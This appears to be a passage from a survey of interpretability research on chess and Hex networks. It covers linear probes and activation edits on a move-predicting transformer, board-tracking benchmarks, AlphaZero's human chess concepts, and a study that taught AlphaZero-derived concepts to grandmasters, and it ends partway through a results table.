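The probes label pieces as "mine" or "yours" instead of white or black. The idea comes from earlier work on Othello, a game played with two-coloured discs. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) recounts that linear probes for black, white and empty squares got more than 20% of squares wrong in a network trained on Othello moves, while more flexible, non-linear probes got as few as 1.7% wrong. In 2023, Neel Nanda and two co-authors found that linear probes work if they classify discs by whether they belong to the player about to move. This labelling suits a network that always predicts the next player's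 move, because the same rule can then apply to both sides.

Karvonen followed this finding by training one set of probes on White's moves and another on Black's. Within either set, "mine" always means the same colour, so the labels "white" and "black" would have given the same score. His result shows that the activations encode the board linearly at each turn, but not which of the two codings the network uses.

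### How much of the network's depth the board takes

The probes are most accurate at layer 6 of the 8-layer network and at layer 12 of the 16-layer one. A board-reading network receives the piece positions as input, so the move-reading network seems to use the first three-quarters of its layers to work them out.

The larger network took 12 layers to work out the board, but it didn't need them all, since the smaller one did it nearly as accurately in six. Karvonen had expected the network to do this as early as possible and use the remaining layers to choose a move. But training rewards only predicting the right next character, so it doesn't directly reward finishing the board early. The early layers may also help choose a move, in which case counting all of them overstates how many layers it takes to work out the board from the moves.

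A newer network represents the board most accurately at an earlier layer. *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar, 2026) describes a 12-layer transformer trained on 94 million Lichess games. It reads moves in UCI notation with one token per square, so a knight's move from g1 to f3 is two tokens. A probe on the input embeddings, before any layer had run, got 78% of squares right. Accuracy rose to 90% after three layers and 95% after six, stayed there until layer eight, then fell to 93–94%. The peak is lower than Karvonen's, perhaps because Davis and colleagues took their probe data from the ends of games, when the pieces have moved furthest from their starting squares.

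### Deleting a piece from the network's board

To test whether the network uses this internal board, Karvonen also edited it. He first let the network choose a move, such as pushing the pawn on c2. He then ran the same text through the network again while subtracting a multiple of the direction in the activations that the c2 probe had learned for "my pawn". If the network relies on its internal board, it should now play as though c2 were empty.

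He did this in 5,000 positions, sampled five moves in each, and counted how many were legal on a board without the piece. Before the edit, 40.5% of the 16-layer network's moves were legal, since it often moved the missing piece. After the edit, 92.0% were legal. The 8-layer network went from 41.0% to 90.4%. The text still described a game with the piece on the board, so the change came from editing the activations alone.

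After the edit, 85.4% of the 16-layer network's moves were legal on the real board, down from 99.9%. Many of the new illegal moves, such as a queen moving from d3 to c2, put another piece on the pawn's square, which the network now treated as empty.

Karvonen's edit to delete the c2 pawn also made the probes' readings of the other pawns less distinct. He tried several combinations of layers and edit strengths and reported the best ones.

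Editing one layer at a time in the 8-layer network shows where the board matters most:

| Edited layer | Moves legal on the altered board |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 23.0% |
| 3 | 47.6% |
| 4 | 73.4% |
| 5 | 85.5% |
| 6 | 77.2% |
| 7 | 56.8% |
| 8 | 42.5% |

An edit at the first layer gives a worse result than no edit, probably because the network hasn't yet built a representation of the board and the added numbers only disrupt its computation. An edit at the last layer barely changes the unedited result of 41.0%, presumably because the network has already computed its move.

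These numbers may help explain a conflicting result. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 move-reading 12-layer transformers and concluded that in most of them the board found by a probe plays no causal role in predicting the next token. Part of their evidence comes from games against an opponent that chose its moves to make the probe's board as wrong as possible. All twelve models trained on random games made illegal moves less often against this opponent than against one that moved at random. If the models relied on the probe's board, errors in it should have led to more illegal moves.

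However, Balogh and Jelasity attached their probes to the last layer, where Karvonen's edits also had almost no effect. The middle layers could use the board and leave an unused copy of it in the last layer. Running the same test with probes on the middle layers would help to settle whether they do.

### Linear probes compared with sparse autoencoders

Davis and colleagues repeated the deletion test on a larger scale and compared two ways of finding the direction to subtract. One was a linear probe like Karvonen's. The other started from a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns without labels to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few features from a large collection. This one had 12,288 features for 768 activations. Researchers hope each feature will stand for a single concept, such as a black bishop on b7.

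The measure was the share of the network's probability that falls on legal tokens. Before any edit, this was 99.7% on the real board and 41.0% on the board without the chosen piece. The second figure is lower because the network puts about 60% of its probability, on average, on its most probable move, which becomes illegal when the piece is removed.

After an edit with a linear probe, the network placed an average of 88.8% of its probability on tokens that were legal on the altered board. Edits based on the sparse autoencoder reached about 41%, an improvement over no edit that was statistically detectable across some 400,000 edits but too small to matter in practice.

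The effect depends on the direction of the edit. When Davis and colleagues added a random vector of the same length as the probe's, the network's top choice stayed the same 98.75% of the time, compared with 0.05% for the probe's vector. They could also edit the positions of several pieces at once. After 1.e4 d5, the network gave 75.8% of its probability to capturing the pawn on d5. They edited the activations to put Black's pawns on d7 and e5 instead, which leaves the e4 pawn with no legal move. The network then gave 76% to moving the d2 pawn and almost nothing to moving the e4 pawn.

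Sparse autoencoders also read the board less accurately, getting at most 88% of squares right compared with 95% for linear probes. Davis and colleagues suspect this is because autoencoders are trained without labels. An autoencoder learns whichever features best reconstruct the activations, and these needn't correspond to pieces and squares. So the failed edits are evidence against this tool, not against the network having a usable board.

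### Do different move orders lead to the same internal board?

G maps many move orders to the same position, so a network that has fully computed the board could discard the order. To test whether the network does this, Davis and colleagues took positions reached by at least ten move sequences and compared the network's activations at the end of each sequence. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

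Move sequences leading to the same position had more similar activations than unrelated sequences at every layer. The difference in similarity was 0.04 before the first layer, 0.44 after layer five and 0.70 after layer twelve. Davis and colleagues conclude that the activations do not depend on the path to the position.

The test does not fully support this conclusion. Positions that ten different sequences reach are probably mostly early ones, and those sequences share many of the same moves in a different order. Unrelated sequences differ in both the board and the moves, so they are easy to tell apart. A stricter test would compare each position with one that differs by a single piece. Keeping track of move order may also help the network, because it learned from human games and earlier moves help to predict what a person will do.

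### Naming the moving piece during training

Some inputs show part of the position, which puts them between a pure move list and a full board. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained 12-layer transformers on UCI moves, with an extra token before some moves naming the type of piece about to move. The game 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3, normally six tokens (e2, e4, e7, e5, g1, f3), might then have a P for pawn before e7. Each added token identifies the type of piece on the square that follows it. The researchers inserted these tokens at random for 15–25% of moves during training and left them out at test time.

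One test of piece tracking gave the network the first 51 to 100 half-moves of a game, followed by the starting square of the piece that moved next. It then checked whether the landing square the network rated most likely was legal.

| Training games | Moves only | Some piece types, in training only | All piece types, in training and testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 74.0% | 88.4% | 87.0% |
| 50,000 | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.7% |
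| 200,000 | 97.7% | 97.0% | 98.2% |

The extra tokens helped a lot with 15,000 games but made almost no difference to legality with 200,000. With 200,000 games, they still made the network slightly better at predicting the actual move (54.7% against 52.0%), but the gain was more than twice as large with 15,000.

On 1,000 test prompts, the moves-only network trained on 15,000 games moved a piece in a way its type can't move 168 times. Adding tokens that name the moving piece cut this to 20. The tokens didn't reduce the number of moves through an occupied square (48 without them and 58 with them), and the number of moves that left the king in check barely changed. Avoiding those errors requires knowing where several pieces stand at once, and the tokens name only the one that is moving.

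Trained on 200,000 games, the moves-only network made just one error about a piece's type. Karvonen's network trained on 16 million games, 80 times as many, so labels like these would probably have improved its tracking only a little. The 2021 result therefore suggests that a network needs fewer training games when its input reveals more of the board, and that enough games can make up for most of what these labels provide.

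Toshniwal and colleagues also limited how much of the game's history the networks could use. When networks trained on 50,000 games had access to only the last 50 tokens, about 25 half-moves, their share of legal moves fell from 92.9% to 86.0%. A position follows from the previous position and the last move, but a network without a stored board has to go back through the moves to locate a rook that hasn't moved since the opening.

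Balogh and Jelasity made the board an extra training target by adding a linear probe to the network and training both together. Against an opponent that moved at random, this reduced the share of games with an illegal move from 10.7% to 7.5% for a model trained on 16 million human games, but raised it from 14.9% to 17.6% for one trained on 8 million Stockfish games.

### Training a network only to output the board

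A network that predicts moves never has to output the position, so its probe scores depend on both its ability to compute G and what its training target requires. *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) separates the two with a benchmark of 10 million Lichess games, in which the network's only task is to output the full position after every move. Each move is one token that gives the starting square, the landing square and any promotion. The answer has 75 parts: 64 squares, the side to move, four castling rights, two for en passant, and four for the two move counters. An answer counts as exact only if all 75 are right.

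The study compared a transformer with three recurrent networks. At every move, a transformer can access all the earlier moves. A recurrent network keeps a fixed-size list of numbers as its memory and updates it with each new move, much as a person playing blindfold updates a mental picture of the board. The three recurrent designs, SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet, differ in how each move can transform this memory.

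The table gives the share of exact positions. The last column uses games of random legal moves, cut to the same lengths as the human games.

| Network | 3M parameters, 1 layer | 8M, 2 layers | 18M, 4 layers | 40M, 6 layers | 40M, random games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 26.7% | 74.4% | 99.86% | 99.96% | 97.4% |
| SLiCE | 41.2% | 96.6% | 99.85% | 99.95% | 96.6% |
| Mamba-3 | 52.0% | 98.1% | 99.94% | 99.99% | 99.0% |
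| Gated DeltaNet | 49.5% | 99.1% | 99.93% | 99.96% | 98.7% |

On human games, all four designs are nearly perfect with four layers. About 17% of the test sequences also occur in training, but the largest networks still got 99.93–99.98% of the rest exactly right.

A transformer trained only to compute the board needs just four layers, so Karvonen's networks probably had enough layers to compute it perfectly. They may have taken longer partly because they had to assemble each move from characters. SAN also leaves out the starting square, so for a move like Nf3 they had to work out which knight could have reached f3. The other likely reason is that they were trained to predict the next character, so computing the board reduced their training error only as far as it helped with that prediction.

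Computing the board is much harder for small networks. The transformer with 8 million parameters, about the size of the smallest ChessBench model, got a quarter of the positions wrong even though computing the board was its only task. A narrower, deeper transformer of the same size might do better, but Walker and Lyons didn't test one.

The recurrent networks' advantage at the smaller sizes also suggests that part of the loss in accuracy comes from the transformer design. To see which feature of the recurrent networks matters, Walker and Lyons compared versions that update their memory in different ways. In diagonal SLiCE, a new move can rescale each number in memory but can't mix it with the others. The full version mixes numbers in blocks of eight and was between 5 and 22 points more accurate on random games of human length. It has more parameters, but it beat the diagonal version even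 when it was the smaller of the two. Each network had only one final training run, so small differences between the designs may be due to chance.

The networks make more errors as a game gets longer. Random games played to the end last about 328 half-moves on average, compared with 69 for human games. On these random games, the largest Mamba-3 network gave the exact position 96% of the time after 80–100 half-moves, 88% after 240–260 and 21% after 400–420. The other designs declined earlier or faster. Gated DeltaNet fell from 87% after 160–180 half-moves to 13% after 240–260.

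After 500 half-moves, no network got all 75 parts of any position right, though each still got 93–97% of the parts right. The move counter is a likely cause, because human games almost never reach move 250 and the networks had little or no practice with numbers that high. Over the full-length random games, Gated DeltaNet got all 64 squares right 87% of the time but both counters right only 66% of the time. The other networks made many errors on the board as well as the counters. The largest transformer, for example, got all the squares right in 81% of positions.

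### Why imitating people leads to an estimate of their rating

Besides the board, Karvonen's probes found an estimate of the players' strength. The text his network reads begins at the first move and contains no ratings, so this estimate also has to come from the moves. He trained a probe on moves 25 to 35 to tell whether White was rated below 1550 or above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time in the 16-layer network, compared with 69.3% in an untrained one.

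The training target gives the network a reason to make this estimate. Suppose r is the player's rating and p is the list of moves so far. The probability of the next move m is then an average over the possible ratings:

P(m | p) = Σᵣ P(r | p) · P(m | p, r)

A beginner and a master often choose different moves in the same position. A network that can estimate a player's skill from the earlier moves will therefore predict the next move better and have a lower loss.

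A network trained on Stockfish's evaluations has no comparable reason. Its label q for a move a depends only on the position that the move list leads to, so learning the player's rating as well doesn't change the expected label:

E[q | p, a, r] = E[q | p, a] = Q(G(p), a)

This would hold even if the network read the full move list, because the target removes the incentive to model the player. The input determines how much evidence about the player is available. A probe for rating might still beat chance in a ChessBench model, because a position in which a queen was carelessly lost is more likely to come from a weak player's game. To show that the network had computed anything about the player, the result would have to be compared with that of a probe on the raw FEN.

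To test whether the network uses its estimate of player skill, Karvonen took the network's average activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted its average over 2,000 games by weak players. He then added this difference to the network's activations, or subtracted it from them, while the network played Stockfish at its weakest level. Adding it raised the 16-layer network's score from 69.6% to 72.3%, and subtracting it lowered the score to 11.9%. At least 98% of the moves were still legal, so the subtraction made the network play badly but left it able to make legal moves.

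Adding the difference produced only a small gain, which is consistent with the network already playing about as well as it can. The average rating in its training games, 1690, is above its own strength. The gain was much larger when games started with random moves, which the network seems to treat as a sign of weak players.

Unlike networks that read only moves, Maia-2 reads the board. It predicts human moves and takes the players' ratings as input. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) kept the position the same and changed only the rating. It trained probes for 172 concepts, such as threats to particular pieces. Their average accuracy was about 96% and barely changed with the rating, but the moves Maia-2 chose changed a great deal. On positions where it blunders at low ratings and finds the best move at high ones, it chose the best move only 14.4% of the time when set to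 the lowest ratings. Retraining just the final layer raised this to 82.8%, which means that the earlier layers still held most of what the network needed to find the move.

The rating in Maia-2 therefore seems to change how the network uses its information about the position. Karvonen suspects something similar in his networks, where the rating probe is most accurate at the last layer, later than the board probe. He suggests that the network's estimate of the rating influences which of the possible moves it selects.

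### What the same probe means in a network that is given the board

A board-reading network receives the piece positions as input, so a probe score of 99.6% in a later layer would mean it had lost a little information.

A probe could still show where information moves within the network. In a ChessBench model, the token for a8 starts out holding the contents of a8, so reading the piece from that token is a simple lookup. Reading it from the token for h1 would show that attention had carried the information across the board. The network would not have had to work out where the piece was, though, because the input gives its position.

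The deletion test also means something different for a network that reads the board. A researcher can easily delete a piece from the FEN and see which move the network chooses. Editing the activations would reveal only one more thing, the point at which later layers stop using the piece's position.

The two kinds of network can be compared more fairly on properties that neither input states directly, but researchers have to verify this for each property and input format. A probe for whether a king is in check would prove little in Karvonen's networks, because they read SAN, which marks most checks with a plus sign. A network that reads FEN or UCI has to work out whether the king is in check.

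## Which human chess concepts were found in AlphaZero?

AlphaZero receives the piece positions as input, so McGrath and colleagues probed its network for judgements about the position, such as how safe a king is, whether a queen is under attack and which side has the better position overall. The input does not include these judgements, and the network was not explicitly trained to predict them. It learned only from its own games. If it still developed something like king safety, the likely reason is that king safety helps predict who will win.

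McGrath and colleagues released the preprint in 2021 and published a journal version in November 2022. Vladimir Kramnik, a member of the team, is a former world champion.

### A concept as a function of the position

AlphaZero's input covers the last eight positions and consists of 119 planes of 8 × 8 numbers, or 7,616 numbers in total. The network in the study has 20 layers, and each layer outputs 256 numbers for every square, or 16,384 numbers per layer.

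McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that takes the network's input and returns a number. The function for the bishop pair returns 1 if the player to move has a bishop on each colour of square, and 0 otherwise. Other concepts return a count or a score on a continuous scale.

Ninety-three concepts came from Stockfish 8, an older version of the engine that evaluates positions by adding up hand-written terms. Its mobility term depends on how many squares the pieces attack. Its king safety term depends on the pieces attacking squares near the king and the pawns sheltering it, among other things. Other terms cover material, threats, space and passed pawns, and a total score combines everything. Most terms have separate versions for the middlegame and the endgame, and for White, Black and the difference between them.

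McGrath and colleagues wrote another 116 concepts themselves, including forks, pins, control of open files and many features of pawn structure. A "human concept" in this study is therefore one that someone has written as code. Vaguer ideas, such as having the initiative, aren't on the list.

### Fitting the sparse probes

The researchers sampled 100,000 human games from the ChessBase archive, removed duplicate positions, and computed every concept and the network's activations for the remaining positions. For each concept, layer and saved version of the network, they fitted a linear probe to at most 100,000 positions and tested it on 30,000 others. Because they used the same human positions throughout, changes in a probe's accuracy came from the network, not the games.

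A layer has 16,384 activations, so an ordinary linear fit could easily memorise accidents of the training positions. McGrath and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the size of the weights. For a continuous concept, the probe minimises

(1/N) Σₙ (w·zₙ + b − cₙ)² + λ(Σᵢ |wᵢ| + |b|)

where zₙ is the list of activations for position n, cₙ is the true value of the concept, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes most of the weights to exactly zero, so the probe has to work with a small share of the activations. Such a probe is called *sparse*.

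To score the continuous concepts, they used r², which compares the probe's errors with those of always guessing the average value c̄:

r² = 1 − Σₙ (cₙ − ĉₙ)² / Σₙ (cₙ − c̄)²

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. For yes/no concepts, the researchers balanced the data so that half the answers were yes, then rescaled the accuracy so that guessing also scores 0.

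The control on the raw input matters because a network can only lose information about the position or rearrange it so that a simple formula can use it. A probe measures how far that rearrangement has gone.

### Which concepts became predictable

McGrath and colleagues present most results as *what-when-where plots*, with network depth on one axis and training time on the other. The table summarises the main patterns in the trained network.

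| Concept | How well a probe predicts it |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's total score | r² above 0.75 after ten layers, from 64,000 training steps onwards |
| The player can capture the opponent's queen | High accuracy, rising over the early layers |
| The opponent could give mate if it were their turn | High accuracy, rising through the whole network |
| Stockfish's threats score | Fairly low, with a peak in an early layer and then a sharp fall |
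| Stockfish's material and imbalance scores | Peak in an early layer, then a sharp fall |
| One player's piece count | Easy everywhere, including from the raw input |
| Pawns on the same colour as a player's only bishop | Low everywhere |

The timing for the total score was typical. The score was almost unpredictable at the start of training, but predictions of it began to improve markedly after 16,000 steps and levelled off at 128,000. Predictions of many other concepts began to improve at around 32,000 steps. Most of the improvement came in the first eighth of the million-step run. A second run from different random weights gave very similar plots.

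The gradual rise with depth is partly due to the network's design. Each 3 × 3 convolution passes information only one square in any direction, so information about a bishop on a1 needs at least seven convolutions to reach h8. A threat from an adjacent piece can therefore show up earlier in the network than a threat from across the board.

The mate threat is harder to explain in this way, because the network has to work out what the opponent could do next and whether the king could escape. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network looks at least one move ahead, even though it runs without search. Its training helps explain this, because it learns to predict moves chosen by a search that has already examined the consequences. A probe can't show how many moves ahead the network looks, and researchers have since studied that question in Leela with activation patching.

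The falls in accuracy suggest that the network uses some quantities partway through and then either discards them or stores them in a form that a linear probe can't read. A researcher who examined only the last layer would have concluded that the network barely represented Stockfish's threats or imbalance terms.

The poorly predicted concepts mostly concern pawns. McGrath and colleagues suspect the sparsity penalty is the cause, because there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces, so a probe needs more weights to cover them. If they are right, the low scores could come from the probing method, and the network might still represent pawn structure well.

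The difference in total piece value between the two sides shows how strongly the sparsity penalty can affect a result. This difference is a linear function of the input planes, so an unrestricted linear probe could compute it perfectly from the raw input. The sparse probe predicts it only after the network has trained, and better in deeper layers, because by then a few activations contain what had been spread over hundreds of input numbers. So when the sparse probe predicts a quantity better from a layer than from the raw input, the network has put that quantity into a more compact form, but the calculation may have been easy.

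### When the probe disagrees with Stockfish

McGrath and colleagues also examined the 0.05% of test positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In twelve of these, the probe's score was too favourable to White, and in all twelve White could capture Black's queen, often without losing any material in return.

The reason is that the two engines handle exchanges differently. When Stockfish 8's search reaches the middle of an exchange, it looks further ahead until the exchange is over, so its evaluation function doesn't need to anticipate the recapture. AlphaZero's search has no such extension, so training favors a network that detects when a queen is about to be captured. The probe was trained to copy Stockfish's score, but it could use only what AlphaZero's network had computed.

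A probe's errors can therefore show where the network's judgement differs from the engine's. The researchers found this pattern in the first combination of concept, layer and training step they tried, so they hadn't searched many cases to find it.

### From concepts to opening moves

To find out how concepts relate to the network's output, McGrath and colleagues left out the activations and predicted AlphaZero's value v directly from a short list of concept scores:

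v̂ = tanh(w·c + b)

The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. With only the differences in piece counts as inputs, the fitted weights approached the conventional piece values after 128,000 steps. With six of Stockfish's terms as inputs, material was the first to matter, at 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed at 32,000 and later. Space came late and had a low weight, and imbalance had almost no weight.

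Opening play changed over the same period. For the first 25,000 steps, the network gave all 20 possible first moves roughly equal probability. Then the probabilities of 1.e4 and 1.d4 rose quickly, and 1.e4 became an established choice within about 10,000 steps, or 1% of the training run. Black's 20 possible replies to 1.e4 also started out about equally likely, so four standard ones (c5, c6, e5 and e6) together had about 20% of the probability. Their share rose to 80% between 25,000 and 60,000 steps.

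The order makes sense, because an opening move such as 1.e4 helps the network only if it can already tell that active pieces are useful. But the overlap in time doesn't prove that the concepts caused the change in openings. The step numbers also depend on the training setup, such as how often the program updates the network that generates its games.

Kramnik provided a partly independent check. Before he saw the numbers, he studied 100 games between each pair of successive versions of AlphaZero. He thought the version at 16,000 steps misjudged material in complex positions and the version at 32,000 steps exploited this. From 32,000 to 64,000 steps, and again from 64,000 to 128,000, he saw the main difference in king safety, particularly in judging which attacks would work. The value predictions gave the same order.

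Kramnik also suspected that tactical skill came before positional skill. McGrath and colleagues tested this with 1,000 games from tactical openings and 1,000 from positional ones. The version at 64,000 training steps beat the version at 32,000 by 365 Elo points in the tactical games and 343 in the positional ones. The version at 128,000 beat the one at 64,000 by 152 and 123. Both differences are in the direction Kramnik expected, but they are small, and the first could easily be chance.

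Human openings and AlphaZero's openings developed in opposite directions. Almost all recorded human games from before 1800 begin with 1.e4, and the variety grew over the centuries. AlphaZero began by trying every opening move and then narrowed its choices. Its final choices also depended partly on chance. After 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5, two training runs gave about 90% of the probability to 3...Nf6, and two others gave nearly as much to 3...a6. Chess theorists regard both moves as sound.

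### Looking for patterns without naming them first

Probes can only find concepts that the researchers thought to test. McGrath and colleagues therefore also used *non-negative matrix factorisation*, which compresses the activations without labels. It approximates the 256 numbers on each square as a weighted sum of 36 patterns, or *factors*, with no negative weights. Drawing a factor's weights on the board shows the squares where it is active.

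Some factors had a clear meaning. Factors in the early layers corresponded to the diagonal moves available to the player and to the opponent. In the first layer these covered only moves of up to three squares, and longer moves appeared deeper in the network, as expected from the limited reach of the convolutions. A factor in the third layer tracked how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square, which would help in calculating exchanges. Another seemed to mark good moves for the player, including capturing an undefended queen. Most factors in the later layers remained unexplained.

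The researchers also measured how single activations varied with the pieces on the board over 1.4 million positions. Some activations responded to the same feature in all 20 layers, such as opposing pawns in the centre. One in the first layer responded to a row of pawns in the centre, but it also varied with the rooks on a1 and a8. A first-layer activation near e4 can't receive information from the corners, so the rooks appeared only because this pawn formation is common in openings, when the rooks are usually still on their starting squares.

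McGrath and colleagues warn that the same kind of error can affect probes. A probe for one concept may have found a different concept that usually occurs with it, and testing on new positions from similar games wouldn't reveal the mistake. They also think no particular r² score shows that a concept is definitely present. A low score for threats, for example, could mean that the network doesn't compute them, or that it computes them but weighs them differently from Stockfish.

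Changing the position to test whether the network uses a concept is also difficult, they point out, because concepts depend on each other. For example, if the opponent's queen is pinned to its king, moving the queen away to remove the threat of capture also puts the king in check. Editing the activations avoids this problem but can put the network in a state that no real position would produce.

### Are the concepts used? A test in Hex

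In Hex, two players take turns filling cells, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board. The game has well-known patterns with clear consequences. In a *bridge*, for instance, two of a player's pieces have two empty cells between them, and if the opponent fills one, the player can fill the other and stay connected. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde et al., 2022) studied nine such concepts in an AlphaZero-style agent that plays on a 9 × 9 board.

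They trained linear probes on 2,500 boards for each concept. As a control, they trained the same probes on boards with the cells scrambled in a fixed way. A scrambled board contains the same information but makes no sense as Hex, so the gap between the two accuracies measures how much the network's knowledge of the game contributes. The probes were clearly more accurate on the real boards. Probes for patterns that could win the game at once did best in the final layers, while probes for patterns that would only help later did best in the middle layers.

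The researchers then tested the agent's behaviour on 100 boards built for each concept. For patterns that help a player connect, the agent had to reply correctly to a forcing move or lose. For patterns that make a cell worthless, the test was whether the agent avoided playing there. By the end of training, the agent could use all the helpful patterns to win.

The agent with search began to pass these tests earlier in training than the network alone did. We would expect this from AlphaZero-style training, since the network learns to predict the moves that search selects. In this sense the concepts came from the training target, although nobody had labelled any bridges.

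The Hex results from Lovering and colleagues make it more plausible that AlphaZero uses some of the chess concepts that probes find, but the evidence is limited. They didn't alter the Hex network's representation of a pattern to see whether its moves changed. They also note that an agent could pass the tests for helpful patterns by habitually blocking the opponent's nearly complete chain. Hex patterns also have a definite right answer, whereas a judgement such as king safety rarely settles which chess move is best.

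### Searching for concepts that people don't have

People had already named all the concepts discussed so far. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract new ones from AlphaZero and teach them to grandmasters. They note in the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, that people have mostly used engines to ask about particular positions or moves.

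The researchers started with positions from AlphaZero's own games in which the final network and an earlier version, 75 Elo points weaker, preferred different moves. AlphaZero therefore learned its choice in these positions late in training. For each position, they ran the search and recorded the line it chose and worse lines it had explored and rejected.

They assumed that the search preferred its line because of some concept, and that this concept corresponds to a direction v in the activations. If z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t half-moves of the preferred line and a rejected one, they looked for the sparsest v such that

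v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t up to the end of the line

Along the preferred line, then, the concept is always at least as strong as along the rejected one. For a plan that works by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. (A vector of zeros would also satisfy the condition as written, so the solver presumably enforced some minimum gap.)

Schut and colleagues tested versions of this method on known concepts. A vector for the presence of a piece satisfied 99% of the conditions on new examples in the last layer that the policy and value outputs share. Vectors for strategic themes satisfied 92%, and those for Stockfish's terms 76% on average. The vector for Stockfish's imbalance score satisfied only 50–60%, which is close to chance. This agrees with the earlier finding that the later layers no longer contain that score in linear form.

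To test whether the vectors affect play, the researchers pushed the network's activations towards the vector for a strategic theme and measured the share of puzzles on that theme that its policy solved. The share rose, and most for the vectors that had satisfied the most conditions on new examples. This is more direct evidence that the network uses the concepts than a probe gives, because the researchers changed the activations and saw the moves change.

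### Filtering for teachable and novel concepts

The method produces many vectors, and many of them represent familiar ideas or apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues kept only the concepts they could teach to another network, the student. The student was the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the best moves. They collected example positions, called *prototypes*, for each concept, then trained the student on some of them and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained another student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

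Students trained on a concept's prototypes improved much more on that concept than students trained on random positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

The researchers then filtered the concepts for novelty. They passed 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. In the last shared layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions and those from human games 7,857. The inputs spanned nearly the same number of dimensions for both sets, 728 and 730. The researchers kept a concept only if they could always reconstruct its vector more accurately from the AlphaZero activations than from the human ones. This removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors. After both filters, fewer than 2% of the original vectors remained.

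This definition of novelty is narrow. A direction counts as novel if it is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games, as represented by AlphaZero's own network, so a plan that people know but rarely play would also count.

### Four grandmasters

The four participants were the grandmasters Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Three were rated between 2700 and 2800, and one between 2600 and 2700. Each worked at home on puzzles from three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase.

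The players first spent two hours choosing moves for puzzles and writing down their reasoning. They then spent an hour studying AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, and had two hours for new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the written reasoning was wrong. The table doesn't identify the players.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying | Puzzles in total |
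|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 36 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 36 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 36 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 48 |

All four grandmasters improved, but the percentages make the improvements look larger than they are. The percentages are consistent with twelve puzzles per phase for three of the players and sixteen for the other. If those counts are right, the fourth grandmaster solved seven puzzles after studying, up from six before, and the four together went from 13 correct answers to 24 out of 52. If all the puzzles were equally hard, chance alone would produce a gap that large only a few times in a hundred.

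Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles could vary in difficulty. They also describe no control group of grandmasters. Grandmasters who had studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions might have improved just as much, by learning that the expected answer was often a quiet, surprising move. The researchers used this kind of control only for the student networks. Kramnik was also familiar with AlphaZero's play, since he had helped to study it in 2021.

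The experiment shows that strong players can get better at predicting AlphaZero's moves after an hour of study. It is weaker evidence that they learned particular concepts, and it wasn't designed to test whether they would win more games.

The written comments give some idea of what the grandmasters learned. In one position, a grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, the natural square. AlphaZero first played it to g5, which invites Black to chase it away with the pawn move h6, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn on h6 weakens Black's king, and in one line that weakness justifies giving up the queen for a knight and a bishop. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept at first, and two out of four after studying. On another concept, giving up material for space, a player found AlphaZero's move before the study phase but missed it in a later puzzle.

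Other comments showed a disagreement about what makes a move good. In one endgame AlphaZero chose a pawn move that forced a draw. A grandmaster objected that this was the worst practical choice, because the position carried no risk for Black and the opponent could easily have gone wrong. AlphaZero had learned to predict results against an opponent as strong as itself, so its training did not teach it to favor drawn positions in which a human might make a losing mistake.

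## Does a transformer trained on Stockfish's evaluations hold the same concepts?

AlphaZero and the largest ChessBench model both read the board but learned from different targets, so comparing them could show whether the human concepts a network represents depend on its training target.

McGrath and colleagues chose AlphaZero partly because it was trained without human data. The ChessBench model had some indirect human influence, because Ruoss and colleagues note that Stockfish 16's network learned from the evaluations of an earlier version, which used human rules of thumb. If the training target determines which concepts a network develops, the ChessBench model should be at least as likely as AlphaZero to develop human ones.

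### Six strategic themes

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, looked for six themes in the 270M model. They used the Strategic Test Suite, 1,500 positions that experts sorted by theme. One theme is the knight outpost, a square in enemy territory where a pawn protects the knight and no enemy pawn can drive it away. The others are centre control, pawn play in the centre, open files and diagonals, advancing the a-, b- and c-pawns, and advancing the f-, g- and h-pawns.

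The researchers ran the network on each position together with the move it chose, recorded the activations at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15, and trained three kinds of probe on them. The first, the *concept vector*, adapts the method that Schut and colleagues used on AlphaZero. It is a sparse direction in the activations, chosen to rank a position with the theme above one without it in as many pairs as possible. The second is logistic regression, a linear probe that outputs a probability. These two read only the 1,024 numbers at the last token, where the network takes in the candidate move and produces its estimate. The third is a small neural network that reads all 79 tokens.

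The table shows the accuracy of the first two probes after training on standard chess.

| Theme | Concept vector, standard chess | Concept vector, Chess960 | Logistic regression, standard chess | Logistic regression, Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 81.8% | 72.6% |
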